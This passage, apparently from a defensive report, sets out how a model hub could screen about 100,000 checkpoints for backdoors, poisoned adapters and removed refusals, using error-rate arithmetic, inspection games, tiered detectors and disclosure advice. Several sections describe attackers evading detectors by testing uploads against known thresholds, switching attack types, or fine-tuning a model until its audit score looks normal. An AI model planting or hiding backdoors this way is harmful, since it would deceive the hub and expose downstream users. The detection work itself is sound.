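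The same approach provably removes backdoors when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or another suitable mathematical pattern. It requires no assumptions about the suspect model and no access to its weights. But nobody knows of such a pattern for the right reply to an arbitrary question, so the method doesn't yet apply to chatbots.

### The evasive-trojans contest of 2022

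Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe a competition that measured how far detection could fall. In one track, each team trained 200 small networks for recognising handwritten digits, with backdoors that worked more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on the networks and recorded the highest AUROC. The last column converts it into a detection rate, using the two bell curves from the TrojAI section:

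| Backdoored networks | Highest AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 71% |
| Organisers' evasive version | 0.74 | 23% |
| Top three entries | 0.49 to 0.54 | 5% to 7% |

The scoring exaggerated the fall somewhat. It rewarded teams for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, and a detector that does worse than chance becomes useful when its scores are reversed. But the third detector fell to chance even though the organisers had trained it on the submitted networks.

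In the final round, teams had to detect backdoors made with one of the top three evasion methods. The three older detectors had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60, while the best new ones scored between 0.997 and 1.00. Detection became nearly perfect again only because defenders could respond to an attack that no longer changed, whereas an attacker on a public hub can also respond to new detectors.

### What adaptation does to error rates

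An attacker who has a copy of a detector and its threshold can test a file before uploading it. If half of the attackers in the running example do this and upload only files that pass, the first test's detection rate falls from 90% to 45%. It still gives 4,995 false alarms, because honest uploaders have no reason to change what they upload, so its predictive value drops from 1.8% to 0.9%. A detection rate measured on attackers who didn't adapt is an upper limit, but the false-alarm rate remains valid as long as the clean files stay similar.

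Keeping the threshold secret helps only if the scan results are also secret. A hub that shows every uploader the results lets attackers test their files on the hub itself.

Attackers can also switch to a kind of tampering that the tests miss. Suppose a test catches 90% of one kind and 10% of another, and 80 of the 100 tampered checkpoints are of the first kind. The test catches 74 of the 100. If attackers reverse the split, it catches only 26. True alarms would fall by almost two-thirds, and the hub might conclude that tampering had become rarer, although the number of tampered checkpoints had not changed.

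To notice the switch, the hub has to examine some files that passed. With a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one in 1,300 of those files would be tampered with, so a random sample would need to be large. A small test set of newly designed backdoors would reveal a gap in the detector sooner, but not how many attackers were exploiting it.

### When imperfect screening still deters

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who might break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected person can manipulate. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) studies a version that fits checkpoint screening well, in which an imperfect manual check follows an imperfect alarm.

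Suppose that tampering brings the attacker a gain of 10 and that being caught brings a penalty of 50, such as prosecution or the loss of a trusted account. The expected result is:

10 − 50c, where c = d × (share of alarms reviewed) × (success rate of a review)

Tampering doesn't pay if c, the chance of being caught, is above 20%. If a review finds 80% of the backdoors it looks for, the results are:

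| Detection rate | Chance of being caught if every alarm is reviewed | Attacker's expected result | Share of alarms to review to make tampering break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | −26 | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | −10 | 50% |
| 25% | 20% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 8% | +6 | Not possible |

With the 90% test, the hub can deter tampering by reviewing a little over 28% of about 5,000 alarms, or roughly 1,400 files. Without any test, it would have to review 25,000 files chosen at random. If the test detects less than 25% of tampered files, even reviewing every alarm won't deter tampering. An attacker who adapts can therefore make tampering profitable by pushing the detection rate below 25%, even if the test still catches some tampered files.

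The penalty matters as much as the detection rate. If an anonymous uploader risks a penalty of only 5, tampering is worthwhile even when the hub always catches it. But if the hub screens files before publishing them, a caught attacker also loses the gain of 10, for a total loss of 15. Tampering is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 67%, and the 90% test can achieve that if reviewers check at least 93% of its alarms.

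Deterrence is hard to keep up because its success makes the reviews look pointless. If nobody tampers, every alarm is false and the hub will want to review fewer of them, which makes tampering profitable again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) explains that in the simplest version of the game, rule-breaking settles at the rate where an inspection is just worth its cost.

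If a review costs 1 and catching a tampered file is worth 1,000 to the hub, the model by Cavusoglu and colleagues gives these results for the penalty of 50, assuming there are enough would-be attackers:

| Test, with a 5% false-alarm rate | Tampered files per 100,000 | Files reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 25,000 |
| 90% detection | 7 | 1,400 |
| 20% detection | 148 | 11,000 |

The 20% test saves work but leads to more tampering than no test. Files that pass it look slightly safer, so the hub doesn't find them worth reviewing until tampering has become more common. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* likewise concludes that an alarm system is valuable because it deters attackers, and that it deters them only if its detection rate is above a critical value.

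Doubling the penalty would leave the number of tampered files in this equilibrium at 7, because the hub would need half as many reviews to restrain attackers and would cut its reviews to match. In simulations by Ishikawa and Fontanari, however, where people copied whoever was doing better, high penalties did suppress crime. Penalties close to the gain from crime also suppressed it, and medium penalties worked worst.

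The hub can do better if it commits to a review rate in advance. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit this way deters the other side from cheating for as long as inspections remain. With the 90% test, the hub could promise to review a random 30% of alarms, about 1,500 files, and keep doing so even when it finds nothing. It can safely publish that rate, because knowing it doesn't tell an attacker which files the reviewers will pick.

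All of this assumes that attackers weigh gains against penalties and that a review can find what they planted. A government that faces no penalty has little to lose by trying. If reviewers can't recognise a backdoor even after an alarm, the attacker's chance of being caught is zero at any review rate.

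## A worked screening plan for 100,000 checkpoints

The table below compares the main tests described so far by what they look for, what they need and how well their makers measured them. It includes the revised detector that *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tried on three model families. The percentages in brackets are one-sided 95% bounds, which give the lowest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate that fit the counts.

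| Test | Looks for | Needs besides the checkpoint | Tampered flagged | Clean flagged | Work per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Poisoned adapters | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model family | 50 of 50 (94%) | 0 of 50 (5.8%) | Arithmetic on four small matrices |
| Lelle, weight statistic | Poisoned adapters | Clean adapters of the same base and rank | 30 of 30 (90%) | 0 of 4 (53%) | Under a second on one core |
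| Zeng and colleagues, five measurements | Edited neurons | Labelled edited and clean models | 32 of 35 (79%) | 3 of 31 (23%) | Arithmetic on one block |
| Bulut, output comparison and language model | Redirected addresses | Base model, 31 clean fine-tunes, a brief | 46 of 47 (90%) | 1 of 160 (2.9%) | Six short passes and one review |
| Bulut, weight page and language model | Redirected addresses | Base model, 52 clean fine-tunes, a brief | 40 of 47 (74%) | 7 of 320 (4.1%) | One 12-second review |
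| Hurtado | Removed refusals | Trusted base model | 53 of 57 (85%) | 5 of 37 (26%) | Prompts to the model, arithmetic on its weights |
| Tanveer's Neural Sentinel | Triggered commands | Nothing | 4 of 5 (34%) | 0 of 17 (16%) | 7 to 146 seconds |
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra audit | Edited neurons | Nothing | 83 of 114 (65%) | 1 of 103 (4.5%) | Up to two hours |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed responses | Nothing | 36 of 41 (76%) | 0 of 13 (20.6%) | 510 generated texts, then scoring |

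None of these clean samples is large enough to show a false-alarm rate below 2.9%. At that rate, a test would wrongly flag about 2,900 of the 100,000 checkpoints, so the checkpoints flagged by even the best-measured test need a second test.

The bounds are also somewhat optimistic, because many of the tampered models share a base model and a training recipe. Lelle and Hurtado also chose their thresholds using the same models they counted. For model families left out of the calibration, Hurtado's 95% intervals are 81% to 96% for detection and 3% to 22% for false alarms.

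The last column excludes the work of downloading and loading the files, which can be the larger part of the total. Hurtado listed 273 public models but fully processed only 71, as many as the budget for a single workstation allowed.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Most of these tests give a score, and the screener has to decide how high a score justifies more work. That depends on the base rate b, the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. For any score, the likelihood ratio is how often tampered checkpoints get that score divided by how often clean ones do. The screener should flag a checkpoint when:

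likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) × cost of a false alarm) / (b × cost of a miss)

The rule follows from comparing the expected losses of passing and flagging a checkpoint. Losses come only from passing a tampered checkpoint or flagging a clean one. The inequality holds when passing has the larger expected loss.

Suppose a false alarm wastes one hour of a reviewer's time and a miss does as much harm as 100 wasted hours. If one checkpoint in 1,000 has been tampered with, review is justified when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 10. An alarm from the first test in the running example multiplies the odds of tampering by 18, so it justifies review. If one in 10,000 has been tampered with, the ratio has to exceed 100. An alarm from the first test is then not enough on its own, but alarms from both tests multiply the odds by 1,440, so together they justify review.

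The figure of 18 is an average over all scores above the test's threshold. A score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than this average, and a very high score is stronger evidence.

Some detectors use thresholds chosen without regard to the base rate. Hurtado maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as Youden's J. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do the same whenever the clean and poisoned scores in their validation set overlap. This amounts to flagging every checkpoint with a likelihood ratio above 1. That rule treats misses and false alarms as equally bad when half the test set is tampered with, but in a pool where one checkpoint in a thousand is tampered with, it makes sense only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Hurtado's threshold would give about 13,500 false alarms in the running example.

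For some scores, adjusting the threshold helps little. In Bulut's main test, the language model scored the backdoored fine-tunes it caught between 68 and 96, and those it missed between 2 and 20. It wrongly flagged 12 of 960 clean fine-tunes, with scores between 60 and 90. No fine-tune scored between 21 and 59, so a threshold of 25 gives the same verdicts as one of 55. A threshold above 90 would remove every false alarm but also miss some of the backdoored fine-tunes the language model caught.

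### Thresholds from ranked clean scores

The cost rule requires knowing how tampered checkpoints score, which nobody can know for an attack that has not happened yet. A ranking needs only clean models. Suppose a screener has scores for n clean reference models and tests a new clean checkpoint of the same kind. Its score is equally likely to fall in any of n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it beats all the others is 1/(n + 1). That is the lowest false-alarm rate this method can offer, short of flagging nothing. For other scores, the screener can calculate a p-value:

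p-value = (1 + number of reference models that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With Lelle's four clean adapters, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is 20%. With 400, the number Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used for calibration in each model family, it is 0.25%, or about 250 false alarms in the running example. Reaching 0.1% takes 999 clean models. These rates are averages over all the reference sets the screener might have collected. A particular set of 999 may happen to contain no high scorers, so there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.3%.

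Each architecture and adapter rank needs its own ranking, because thresholds like Lelle's don't transfer. Sometimes the statistic has to change too. The statistic that perfectly separated Lelle's adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B had an AUROC of only 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B, where the average size of the updates separated them perfectly. The phrase test's threshold did transfer to the 7B Qwen model.

Separate rankings require many clean models. If the pool contains 50 combinations of base model and adapter rank, a 0.1% false-alarm rate in each would require about 1,000 clean models per combination, or 50,000 in total. A screener could build rankings for the most popular combinations and send rarer types to a test that needs no reference set. The benefit of separate rankings is that their p-values are comparable across groups, so 0.01 means the same for a small adapter as for a large full fine-tune.

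### Limits on false discoveries and on work

A screener may care less about the false-alarm rate than about the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method in statistics, controls that share without an estimate of the base rate:

1. Choose q, the largest acceptable average share of false alarms among the flagged checkpoints.
2. Sort the p-values of all m checkpoints from smallest to largest.
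3. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q / m.
4. Flag the first k checkpoints.

With q = 50%, the limit Axelsson proposed for intrusion alarms, and m = 100,000, the procedure would normally flag nothing. The smallest possible p-value with 400 reference models is about 0.0025, and the procedure flags checkpoints at that value only if about 500 or more have it. Chance alone would give about 250 clean checkpoints that value, and the 100 tampered ones could raise the total only to about 350.

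With 1,999 reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, and the procedure flags checkpoints with that value if there are at least 100 of them. About 50 clean checkpoints will score higher than every reference model by chance and get that value. If 90 tampered checkpoints do too, the procedure flags all 140, and 64% of the flags are correct. The guarantee fails if the reference models have fewer irregularities than the clean checkpoints in the pool, because too many clean checkpoints then get small p-values.

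The next tier's capacity sets another limit. At 11.7 seconds a page, Bulut's language model can read about 7,400 pages a day if it reads one at a time. A screener can rank the pool by p-value and pass on the first 7,400, or fewer if the rest aren't worth reading under the cost rule. A fixed quota can hide changes, though, because the tier sends on 7,400 files whether the pool has ten tampered checkpoints or a thousand. The screener should record the p-value of the last file sent on each day. A sudden rise or fall means a change in the uploads or the test.

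### Three tiers on paper

Suppose a screener puts three of the tests in series. The five measurements from Zeng and colleagues cover all 100,000 checkpoints. Bulut's language model reads a weight page for each one they flag, and Microsoft's scanner searches whatever remains for triggers. If each test keeps its measured rates and the errors are independent, the results are:

| Tier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Examined | Tampered flagged | Clean flagged | Predictive value |
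|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five measurements | 91.4% | 9.68% | 100,000 | 91 | 9,670 | 0.9% |
| 2. Language model | 85.1% | 2.19% | 9,761 | 78 | 212 | 27% |
| 3. Trigger search, as measured | 87.8% | 0% | 290 | 68 | 0 | 100% |
| 3. Trigger search, at its upper bound | 87.8% | 20.6% | 290 | 68 | 44 | 61% |

The cascade misses 32 of the 100 tampered checkpoints: 9 in the first tier, 13 in the second and 10 in the third. Its second tier takes about 32 hours, and its third generates about 148,000 texts. A person then reviews between 68 and 112 checkpoints, which takes two or three weeks at an hour each.

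The arithmetic shows how error rates multiply, but it can't be used to predict results for a real pool of checkpoints. The three detection rates come from different attacks: edited neurons, redirected web addresses and fixed responses. No experiment has run all three tests on the same tampered checkpoints.

The table could therefore be badly wrong. Suppose the 100 tampered checkpoints are split equally among the three attacks, and each test flags the other two kinds no more often than it flags clean files. A checkpoint with edited neurons would probably reach the second tier, which would flag it only 2.2% of the time. A checkpoint with a redirect would usually not reach the second tier. Even with the trigger search at its upper bound, the cascade would find fewer than one of the 100.

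### Rarer tampering and shared errors

The results also change a great deal if tampering is rarer or if the tests raise false alarms on the same files. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the pool contains 10 tampered checkpoints instead of 100. True alarms fall by 90%, but the workload hardly changes because almost all of it comes from clean files.

Bulut's experiment is a rare measurement of shared false alarms. The language model and the scripted rule were both run on the same pages for 960 clean fine-tunes. The rule flagged 61 and the language model flagged 12. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one, but they shared eight, two-thirds of the language model's false alarms.

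Now suppose that the second tier of the cascade shares two-thirds of its false alarms with the first. Over the whole pool, the language model would wrongly flag about 2,185 checkpoints. About 1,457 of these would be among the files that the first tier passes on, compared with 212 if the errors were independent. The table gives the outcome in each case, with the trigger search at its upper bound:

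| Assumption | True alarms at the end | False alarms after tier 2 | False alarms at the end | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 68 | 212 | 44 | 61% |
| One in 10,000 tampered with | 7 | 212 | 44 | 14% |
| Shared false alarms | 68 | 1,457 | 300 | 19% |
| Both | 7 | 1,457 | 300 | 2% |
| All six error rates at their bounds | 44 | 935 | 193 | 19% |

The last row is unlikely, since all three tests would have to be much worse than their measurements suggest. The overlap in the third row may also be too high for this cascade, because Bulut's two readers saw identical pages, while the five measurements are of neuron lengths and directions. But an unusual file could still trigger both tests, so a screener would have to check the overlap directly.

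A correlation between two sets of scores is a poor substitute for that check. Lelle reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the weight statistic and the phrase test, but 30 of the 34 adapters were poisoned, and both scores tend to rise with the strength of the backdoor. So the correlation is weak evidence of whether the two tests would wrongly flag the same clean adapters.

### Branches first, confirmation later

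A screener who expects several kinds of tampering should not start with detectors in series, because a detector for one kind may be unable to confirm alarms from a detector for another. Bao and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a detector for backdoored adapters, on models trained to comply with harmful requests. Its AUROC was 0.43 against harmlessly trained models and 0.15 against models trained to refuse the same requests, which means it usually rated the refusing model as more suspicious in the second comparison. Their own method, TRACE, scored 0.91 and 0.99 on those comparisons, but its original version did worse than chance on backdoors.

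The first tier should therefore consist of parallel branches, one for each kind of tampering, and each branch should have its own confirming test. Before that, the screener can set aside exact copies of official releases by their hashes and use a lineage test to identify the base model of the rest. The plan then looks like this:

| Suspected change | First test | Confirmation of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
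| A few edited neurons | Five measurements, or subtraction of the base model | Agent audit |
| Poisoned full fine-tune | Output comparison with a score threshold | Language model reads the page, then a trigger search |
| Poisoned adapter | Weight statistics for that base and rank | Output comparison or phrase test |
| Removed refusals | Hurtado's two signals | Harmful prompts to the model and its base |

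A confirming test should clear only the alarm it was meant to check. If a checkpoint has both edited neurons and missing refusals, a trigger search that finds nothing is no reason to drop either alarm.

Running tests in parallel accumulates their false alarms. Suppose the screener runs the five measurements, the output comparison with its score threshold, and Hurtado's audit on every file, with false-alarm rates of 9.7%, 3.1% and 11% respectively. If the errors are independent, the tests together wrongly flag about 22,100 of the 99,900 clean checkpoints. If the 100 tampered checkpoints are divided equally among the three kinds, the tests catch about 88 of them.

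That is far too many files for agent audits of up to two hours each. Setting every branch to a 1% false-alarm rate would cut the total to about 3,000, but it would also lower detection to about 73% for the five measurements and 50% for Hurtado's audit, if their scores follow the bell curves used earlier. The screener can divide the false alarms unevenly among the branches, allowing more where the confirming test takes little work or the tampering would do more harm.

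In the later tiers, each test narrows what the next one checks. For example, the output comparison suggests that a fine-tune changes web addresses, the language model's answer specifies which address replaces which, and a trigger search then looks for the input that causes the change.

### Checking the programme as it runs

Error rates can drift as people upload new kinds of model, so a hub should keep measuring them. One way is to submit checkpoints with known backdoors through the normal upload process, from accounts the reviewers don't recognise, and count how many the cascade finds. The hub has to keep these checkpoints from reaching users.

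A planted model must have a working backdoor, or a screen that correctly passes it will be recorded as having missed one. Bulut's behaviour check is a good template because it also requires correct answers to at least 95% of the prompts without the trigger. Making and checking 1,520 small fine-tunes took 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about a minute and a half each. Larger models would take much longer.

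A hub that plants 20 models a month can notice a large fall in a test's detection rate. A test that normally catches 90% of them will catch 13 or fewer in only about one month in 400, but if its detection rate drops to 45%, that will happen in about 98% of months. The hub could investigate whenever a test catches 13 or fewer. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and results for each kind of tampering need to be counted separately.

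The planted set should include attacks that the detectors' designers did not choose, and some designed to evade detection. Hurtado fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model until the audit's combined score looked normal. The model still gave unsafe answers to all 20 held-out harmful prompts, and it scored 0.58 on a general-knowledge test, compared with 0.59 for the base model. Six ordinary fine-tunes did not evade the weight signal in this way, so a planted set without deliberate evasion would have missed the weakness.

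Planted models can't reveal attacks that nobody thought to plant, so the hub should also examine a random sample of the files that the cascade passed. Suppose GPT-6 Astra audits 300 of them, which takes up to 600 hours, and finds nothing. It could still flag as many as 1% of all the passed files. Since Astra caught only 73% of the edited models in its test, the tampered share could be 1.4%, or about 1,400 in 100,000. The cascade above misses 32, so a sample of this size could reveal a much higher miss rate but is too small to confirm one that low.

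It helps to sample more heavily where misses are likely. For example, the hub might audit 200 of the 2,000 files that scored just below a threshold and 100 of the other 88,000. To estimate the total number of tampered files, it has to weight each find by the number of files it represents, which is 10 in the first group and 880 in the second. A single find in the second group would add 880 to the estimate, so the hub should audit more of that group before drawing conclusions.

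### Estimating how common tampering is

The share of files that a test flags contains some information about the base rate. If r is the flagged share, it is made up of true alarms and false ones:

r = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists use to correct a survey for the errors of its test:

b = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the worked cascade, the first tier flags 9,761 of 100,000 checkpoints, so r is 9.76%. With a detection rate d of 91.4% and a false-alarm rate f of 9.68%, the estimated share of tampered checkpoints is 0.1%, which matches the rate used in the example. But if the true false-alarm rate is 9.0%, the same count gives an estimate of about 920 tampered checkpoints, and if it is 10.5%, the estimate is negative.

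The measured rate is far less certain than that. Three false alarms among 31 clean models are consistent with a rate from 2% to 26%. At 2%, the formula gives about 8,700 tampered checkpoints, and above 9.76% it gives none. The uncertainty about f is more than 200 times as large as the base rate the hub wants to estimate. Measuring f to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 1.3 million clean models.

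The formula works better when tampering is common or false alarms are extremely rare. For a hub, confirmed cases are a more useful starting point. If reviewers confirm 60 tampered checkpoints, the pool contains at least 60, whatever the false-alarm rate. If the cascade finds 68% of planted models, dividing 60 by 0.68 gives an estimate of 88 tampered checkpoints in the pool. This assumes the planted models resemble real attacks, so it is best to report 60 as a minimum and 88 as a rough guess.

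### Whose files come first

A hub can't test everything at once, and a backdoor in a popular model can reach more people, so the hub could run weight tests on high-visibility models first. Microsoft already offers malware scanning for such models in its Foundry service, according to its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

A simple way to order the queue is to multiply each model's estimated probability of tampering by its number of downloads. A model with a 1% probability and 50,000 downloads scores 500, while one with a 50% probability and 200 downloads scores 100, so the first is screened sooner. The download count should include downloads of known descendants.

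Popular files get lower thresholds as well as earlier tests, because missing a tampered file does more harm when more people download it. Suppose that missing one with 100 downloads does as much harm as one false alarm, and that the harm grows in proportion to downloads. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 999 to justify flagging that file, but only about 10 for a file with 10,000 downloads.

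This ordering may overlook an attack aimed at one particular victim, and it ranks new uploads low because they have no downloads yet. Zeng and colleagues also warn users that popularity isn't evidence of safety. The hub should therefore reserve part of its capacity for randomly chosen files, which also supply the sample for its deep checks. It should test the most sensitive kinds of model before publishing them.

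### What to tell the publisher

The publisher of a flagged checkpoint may be the attacker, a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data, or someone whose unusual but harmless file set off a test. In the cascade above, with the trigger search at its upper bound, 44 of the 112 flagged checkpoints are clean. Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged checkpoints rather than rejecting them.

The hub should base what it tells the publisher on the evidence. If it has only a high score, it can ask for the exact base model, the training data and the settings without suggesting wrongdoing. It should keep the score and threshold private. The publisher's answers may resolve the concern. For example, the publisher might explain that a low-rank change to the weights came from extra refusal training, and the hub can check that by testing the model on harmful prompts.

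If a reviewer has found a working trigger, the hub should send the publisher the file's hash, the trigger, the model's response and the steps to reproduce it. If the response could do serious damage, such as running a command on a user's computer, the hub should suspend downloads while the publisher investigates. The message should describe what the model does without saying who caused it, since the trigger may have arisen without anyone planting it.

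If the fault comes from a shared base model or dataset, the hub also has to warn the makers of other fine-tunes. Zeng and colleagues recommend confidential analysis and coordinated disclosure for severe vulnerabilities, as computer emergency response teams do for software. They told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere about their own attack months before publishing it. If people are already using the checkpoint, a long delay leaves them exposed, so the hub may have to warn them before anyone knows the cause.

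Zeng and colleagues also want hubs to show a model's origin and audit status before anyone can download it, and to state that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour. A useful notice would name the tests, give the date and include the file's hash. "No backdoor found by these three tests on 5 December" gives a user much more information than "safe". The hub should remove the notice as soon as the publisher changes the weights, because it has not tested the new file.
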